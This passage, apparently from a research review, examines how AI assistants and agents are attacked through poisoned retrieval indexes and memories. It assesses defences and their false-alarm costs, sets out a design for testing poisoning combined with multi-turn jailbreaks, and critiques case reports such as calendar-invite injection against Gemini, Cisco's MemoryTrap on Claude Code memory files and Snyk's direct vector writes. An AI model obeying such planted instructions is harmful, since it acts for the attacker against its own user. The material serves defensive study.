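Their own defence uses a separate check for each place. To protect the stored conversation, the system computes a short digital fingerprint of it after every turn and checks at the next turn that it still matches, since any change to the text changes the fingerprint. This check caught all 126 altered histories for each model and raised no false alarms. For retrieved texts, the system compares each text's recorded source with a list of expected sources. For the current message, it looks for instructions meant to override others.

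With all these checks in place, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 70% to 0%. This result probably depends on where the planted texts appeared to come from. Giovanny and colleagues acknowledge that the source check can't detect a false text from a source the operator already trusts. For example, if the index copies a public website, a page that an attacker has edited there would still have a good source record.

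The checks would be even less useful against the planted excuses in *Beyond Similarity*. The user did say those things, so the fingerprint matches and the recorded source is correct. Giovanny and colleagues explain that such a check confirms that the stored history is the one the system saved, not that its statements are true.

False alarms differed greatly between the defences. Conventional detectors that look for suspicious patterns flagged 35% to 50% of harmless sessions. A policy of refusing whenever something looked suspicious cut successful attacks to 2.4% but spoiled between 33% and 100% of harmless turns. A design that separated instructions from other text by source let at most 1.2% of attacks succeed, with no false alarms and no loss of usefulness.

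But that design worked only when the planted instructions looked like instructions. The models followed these recognisable instructions in 0.0% of cases. When the researchers rephrased them without the usual signs, the models followed them in 47.7% to 49.5% of cases, about as often as with no defence. An operator who tested only recognisable instructions would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

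Giovanny and colleagues also argue that no filter outside the model can catch every overriding instruction without blocking some legitimate ones. They call this argument informal because it depends on assumptions about models that they don't prove. Their measurements better support the narrower conclusion that the filters they tested either missed rephrased instructions or blocked much ordinary use.

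Harmful content can also be split among several records that are each harmless on their own. A defence that judges one record at a time then has nothing to flag, and none of Giovanny and colleagues' checks flagged split content. But the content did not always work, and its effect on the models stayed below the 50% threshold the researchers had set. They also cite Lin and colleagues (2026), who found that two defences reduced the success of split attacks by only 3.7% and 14.9%, compared with 75% to 100% for attacks that were not split.

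A monitor that follows the whole history could in principle detect the combination, and Giovanny and colleagues recommend such monitoring for split content. But honest users often behave similarly. A student may begin with general questions about a dangerous subject, mention a project and then ask for more detail. Giovanny and colleagues cite work by Leong (2026) on detectors that separated attacks from normal use well in evaluation but, in deployment, raised false alarms on nearly all harmless sessions that followed the same course.

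Even a much better detector could produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of 10,000 conversations are attacks, and a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations. It would flag 9 attacks and about 500 harmless conversations, so about 98% of its alarms would be false. A false-alarm rate that sounds low can therefore still make automatic blocking impractical. The operator might instead use an alarm to trigger a closer check, or to require approval before the agent takes an action it can't undo.

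A monitor with access to the conversation history can still miss an attack, as the two whole-conversation detectors did in the D-Judge tests. Detection is harder when agents have memory, because the planted record and the harmful request may be weeks apart. A monitor would have to keep enough of the earlier session to show where the record came from.

Blocking the request also leaves the memory in place. Chen and colleagues point out that a high rate of blocked attacks doesn't show whether the system has removed the cause, because the same record, or another derived from it, may come back in a later session. In their survey of 683 papers, they found little evidence on repairing such derived records or on retesting an agent after it resumes learning.

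### How to test the combination directly

None of the experiments described so far measures whether a poisoned document makes a multi-turn jailbreak more effective. RAG Security Bench combined poisoning with conversations but included no jailbreaks. In 2025, An and colleagues tested jailbreaks with retrieval and found that many of the prompts failed, but they used a clean document collection and single messages. *Beyond Similarity* used planted memories but only one harmful message.

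A direct test would send the same harmful requests to the same model under four conditions. The success rates in this table are invented.

| | Single-message jailbreak | Multi-turn jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Clean index | 5% | 40% |
| Poisoned index | 15% | 70% |

In this example, poisoning adds 10 percentage points to the single-message jailbreak and 30 points to the multi-turn one. The difference between those increases measures how much the two attacks strengthen each other:

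$$(70 - 40) - (15 - 5) = 20 \text{ percentage points}$$

If the last condition had a success rate of 50% instead of 70%, the result would be zero, meaning that poisoning and conversation would each help the attacker but neither would make the other more effective. Comparing only the poisoned multi-turn attack with a plain request could not show whether one strengthens the other, because both factors change at once.

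Whether the two attacks strengthen each other can also depend on the scale. Poisoning multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 3.4 for the single message and 3.5 for the conversation, so on this scale the attacks hardly strengthen each other. Researchers would have to choose the scale before seeing the results. They should also avoid models that the conversation alone nearly always jailbreaks, because poisoning could hardly raise the success rate further.

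The test would need many trials. With 200 independent trials in each condition, the 95% margin of error on the 20-point result would be about 11 points, so the test could easily miss a true effect of 10 points. Using the same requests in all four conditions might narrow the margin, since some requests are much harder than others.

The clean index would need as many added documents as the poisoned one, on the same subjects but without the harmful content. Otherwise, any difference in results could come from related text alone, which weakened refusals in some of the earlier tests. The single-message attacker should also get as many attempts as the multi-turn attacker has messages.

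The researchers should record at every turn whether the retriever returned a planted document. If multi-turn success didn't rise, they could use this record to tell whether the conversation had moved the search away from the document or the model had received it and refused anyway. Running the conversations with and without query rewriting would show how much of the difference comes from the search. In at least one version of the test, the attacker should be free to steer the conversation towards the planted document, since a user who planted it would know where it is.

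## Reports from deployed assistants and agents

Reports about real products rarely include success rates. Most describe an attack that worked, and many come from companies that sell protection against it. Some are researchers' demonstrations on products the public uses, while others are security companies' proofs of concept on systems they set up themselves. There is much less evidence of people outside the security field trying to influence other people's assistants.

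### Calendar invitations and Gemini

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) reports attacks on three assistants that then ran on models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro: Google's Gemini web app, its Gemini mobile app and Google Assistant. The researchers attacked only their own accounts. Nassi and Cohen work at Israeli universities, and Yair works at SafeBreach, which sells security testing.

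The attacker needs only the victim's email address. He sends an email or a meeting invitation, or shares a file, with instructions in the subject line, title or file name. When the victim asks what is on their calendar, a calendar component fetches the event titles and passes them to the main model, so the attacker's words enter the conversation.

Google had designed the assistants so that one component could not start another directly. The researchers got around this by writing the planted text to take effect one turn later. After the user sent an ordinary reply, the main model would start the second component itself. Text planted in a calendar entry could then make the assistant open an internet-connected window, switch on a boiler or start a Zoom call that streamed the victim's video.

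Gemini also has a long-term memory, called Saved Info, that carries over between sessions. Nassi and colleagues explain how an attack could move from the conversation into this memory, but they did not demonstrate it. They cite a 2025 blog post by Johann Rehberger, who had already demonstrated this attack on the web app. They also infer a phishing attack from a test in which Gemini recommended an investment link, and a self-spreading email attack from a test that leaked email subjects. They demonstrated the other 11 of their 14 attack scenarios themselves.

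The researchers rate 73% of the threats as high risk or worse, although their list shows 10 of 14, or 71%. The rating combines the severity of the harm with a "likelihood" score, which averages factors such as the equipment, skill and preparation time an attacker needs. "Very likely" therefore means the attack is easy to attempt. The researchers don't report how many attempts they made or how many failed.

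Nassi and colleagues told Google about the attacks in February 2025. Google then added more confirmation prompts before sensitive actions, stricter handling of suspicious links, and a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. Google says it reran the original attacks and many variations to check these changes, but gives no numbers. Nassi and colleagues judge that the defences they proposed, such as blocking changes to Saved Info after the assistant has read outside material, could lower every risk to medium or below.

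### Claude Code's memory files

Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, found a way to corrupt the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and called the attack MemoryTrap. It begins when a user asks the agent to set up a software project from an untrusted source and approves installing the packages the project needs. One package runs the attacker's code during installation, a method Cisco acknowledges is not new.

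The code overwrites the agent's memory files for every project. It also changes the user's settings to keep the memory feature on and add the attacker's text to the context before every message. In the version Cisco tested, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, the basic instructions that shape all of a model's answers. The attack therefore carried over to new sessions and other projects, and survived a reboot.

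Cisco first planted a harmless instruction about how to begin each reply, and Claude followed it every time. In a second example, Claude advised the user to store a secret key in the project's source code and gave no warning. Cisco doesn't say how many times it tried this.

Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which Cisco says significantly reduces the problem. According to Cisco, Anthropic treats a machine's user and any scripts run as that user as fully trusted, and holds users responsible for checking the packages they install. Anthropic's position is a reasonable objection to treating MemoryTrap as mainly a memory flaw, since code that can rewrite memory files can often steal the secret key directly. Poisoned memory makes the attack last longer and makes it harder to notice, because the bad advice remains after the user deletes the package and comes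 from a tool the user trusts.

In an April 2026 Help Net Security interview, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco researcher Idan Habler warned that one poisoned memory could spread to other users and agents. Cisco's published test covers one user's machine, so it doesn't demonstrate such spread.

Daniel Vaughan (2026), who writes about coding agents, describes a University of Washington study of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in which the most capable models refused planted instructions but left them in memory, where they remained available to the next session.

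### Proofs of concept on test systems

*RAGPoison* (2025), from the developer security company Snyk, demonstrates a rare kind of poisoning in which the attacker writes vectors directly to the database instead of submitting text. The test system used the chat application Open WebUI, the Qdrant vector database and Gemini, with *Alice in Wonderland* as the document collection. The attacker needs write access to the database, which is sometimes easy to get because Qdrant's default container setup requires no login.

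The attacker reads every stored vector and surrounds it with malicious entries, so that for any query, a malicious entry is closer than the nearest genuine passage. For the book's 179 sections, this took 274,944 entries and about 80 seconds.

An attacker who can only submit text has to guess the search query, which is hard when the system rewrites it. In Snyk's example, Gemini turned a question about the cat in *Alice in Wonderland* into searches for common cat names and cat-name trends. Few attackers would predict those searches, but an attacker who has surrounded every stored passage with poisoned vectors doesn't need to predict the query.

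However, retrieval alone was not enough for the attack to succeed. Gemini 2.0 followed the planted instruction, but Gemini 2.5 did not, even though it received the planted text. Snyk used Gemini 2.0 for its demonstration and explains why it chose the older model.

The attack is also easy to notice and prevent. It multiplied the number of database entries by more than 1,500, and the attacker would have to return to cover new documents. Requiring a login blocks it. An ordinary upload form also prevents this version because the system, not the attacker, computes the embedding, though the attacker can still upload misleading text. For further protection, Snyk recommends a security standard it developed with OWASP.

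Forcepoint's travel-assistant test, published in August 2026, is much weaker evidence. *Beyond Prompt Injection* describes an assistant that reads a web page where hidden text names a fake company as the official emergency booking provider. The assistant saves the claim and, a month later, recommends the company to a user whose flight has been cancelled. Faizan, who wrote the paper, works for Forcepoint, which sells security for AI agents.

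Faizan's published code is a short simulation of memory poisoning with no language model or embeddings. It uses fixed patterns to choose which sentences to save and keywords to retrieve them. The "vulnerable" agent repeats whatever it retrieves, so the attack cannot fail. Faizan calls the example a concept rather than a full attack, but IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* reported it as new research showing that memory poisoning can trick agents.

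The simulated defence has a similar problem. It adds 25 points for each warning sign and blocks a memory that reaches 50. Lack of user confirmation is one warning sign and the word "booking" is another, so the defence would block a true but unconfirmed note about how the user likes to make a booking. Faizan doesn't test how often it would block useful memories.

### Evidence of use in the wild

The best first-hand evidence comes from Microsoft (2026). Over 60 days, its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance.

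The links were typically behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt containing both the summary request and an instruction to treat the company as a trusted source in future. Every case involved a real business promoting itself. Free software makes such buttons easy to add to a website.

These were attempts at memory poisoning, and Microsoft doesn't report how many worked, how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the text or whether any later recommendation changed. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical. Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since it sells the Copilot assistant and the Defender security software,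 and the post includes searches that Defender customers can run to find such links.

The text in these cases also arrives as if the user had typed it, so a defence that treats only documents and web pages as untrusted would probably miss it.

AI News (2026) reported in April that security teams had scanned Common Crawl, an archive of billions of public web pages, and found a growing number of hidden instructions for AI assistants. It attributed the warning to Google researchers. An agent could copy a page containing these instructions into an index or a memory, but the scan doesn't show that any agent stored or obeyed them.

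After Forcepoint published its test, IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* cited David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT services company Conscia. He said that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most demonstrations came from security researchers. His assessment is compatible with Microsoft's findings if "attackers" means criminals and spies, since the 31 companies were advertising. If it includes anyone who tries to change another person's assistant without that person's knowledge, attackers were already using the technique commercially by February 2026.

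Kasabji gives no count either. He points out that an attack may involve no malware or stolen password for ordinary security tools to detect. Victims may never notice a false memory. The lack of known criminal cases is therefore some evidence that such cases are rare, but weaker evidence than it would be for an attack that victims usually notice, such as ransomware.

### What OWASP's categories measure

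OWASP defines vector and embedding weaknesses as flaws in how a system generates, stores or retrieves vectors and embeddings. These flaws could let someone insert harmful content, manipulate a model's output or read sensitive information. Because the category includes data leaks as well as poisoning, even a complete count of its incidents would not show how common poisoning is.

OWASP's separate list for agents, released in December 2025, gives memory poisoning its own entry, ASI06: Memory & Context Poisoning. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* says the main concern is persistence, meaning the system keeps trusting the attacker's content after the first exposure. The two lists overlap on RAG stores, which Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* includes in its summary of the memory entry.

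The OWASP post uses MemoryTrap as its main example, and its author co-leads the memory category and took part in Cisco's research. The category and the case are therefore not independent evidence of the same danger.

Neither category measures how often attacks occur. Experts may list a risk because it could do great harm or because more systems are exposed to it, even if they know of few attacks. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition kept the same ten categories but reordered eight. One of them, excessive agency, rose to third as developers gave models more tools, an explanation based on what could go wrong rather than on a count of incidents.

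### What a case report can establish

A successful demonstration on a real product proves that a route existed in the version tested. The routes in these reports differ in how the attacker's text got in and what later brought it into the model's context:

| Report | How the text got in | What brought it into the context |
|---|---|---|
| Nassi and colleagues | Email, invitation or shared file | A question about the user's emails, events or files |
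| Cisco | Code in an installed package | Automatic loading in every session |
| Snyk | Direct writes to the database | Embedding search |
| Faizan | Hidden text on a simulated web page | Keyword matching |
| Microsoft | A link the user clicked | The assistant's memory feature, if it saved the text |

Of these reports, only Snyk's describes an embedding search, and its attacker chose the vectors directly, bypassing the embedding model. The reports are therefore good evidence that outsiders can get text into an assistant's context or memory, but hardly any evidence that a planted document can outrank genuine ones in a deployed product. Most laboratory attacks on RAG systems depend on that outranking.

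A case report also cannot show how often an attack works. An attack that succeeds 5% of the time will probably work at least once in 50 tries, and a video of that success would look the same as one of an attack that always works. *Hidden in Memory* counted how often live assistants saved planted memories, but only for attacks that had already worked in its own tests.

A fix is equally hard to judge from one case. If the original attack stops working, the company may have blocked every attack of that kind or only that wording. Companies that run assistants could publish better evidence from their own logs, such as how many saved memories came from outside material and how many of those affected a later answer or action. Google's statement and Microsoft's post don't include such figures.

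None of these reports tests whether poisoning weakens refusals over several turns. In all of them, the user is the victim and isn't seeking forbidden help. The planted text in the Gemini study took effect only after a later message, but the attacker took no part in the conversation and couldn't adapt to the replies. Google Assistant read out abusive language in one test, but the attacker had written the words, so the assistant didn't have to produce any harmful content of its own. *PANDORA* tested refusals on a commercial platform in 2024, but its researchers also controlled the customised GPTs' instructions.
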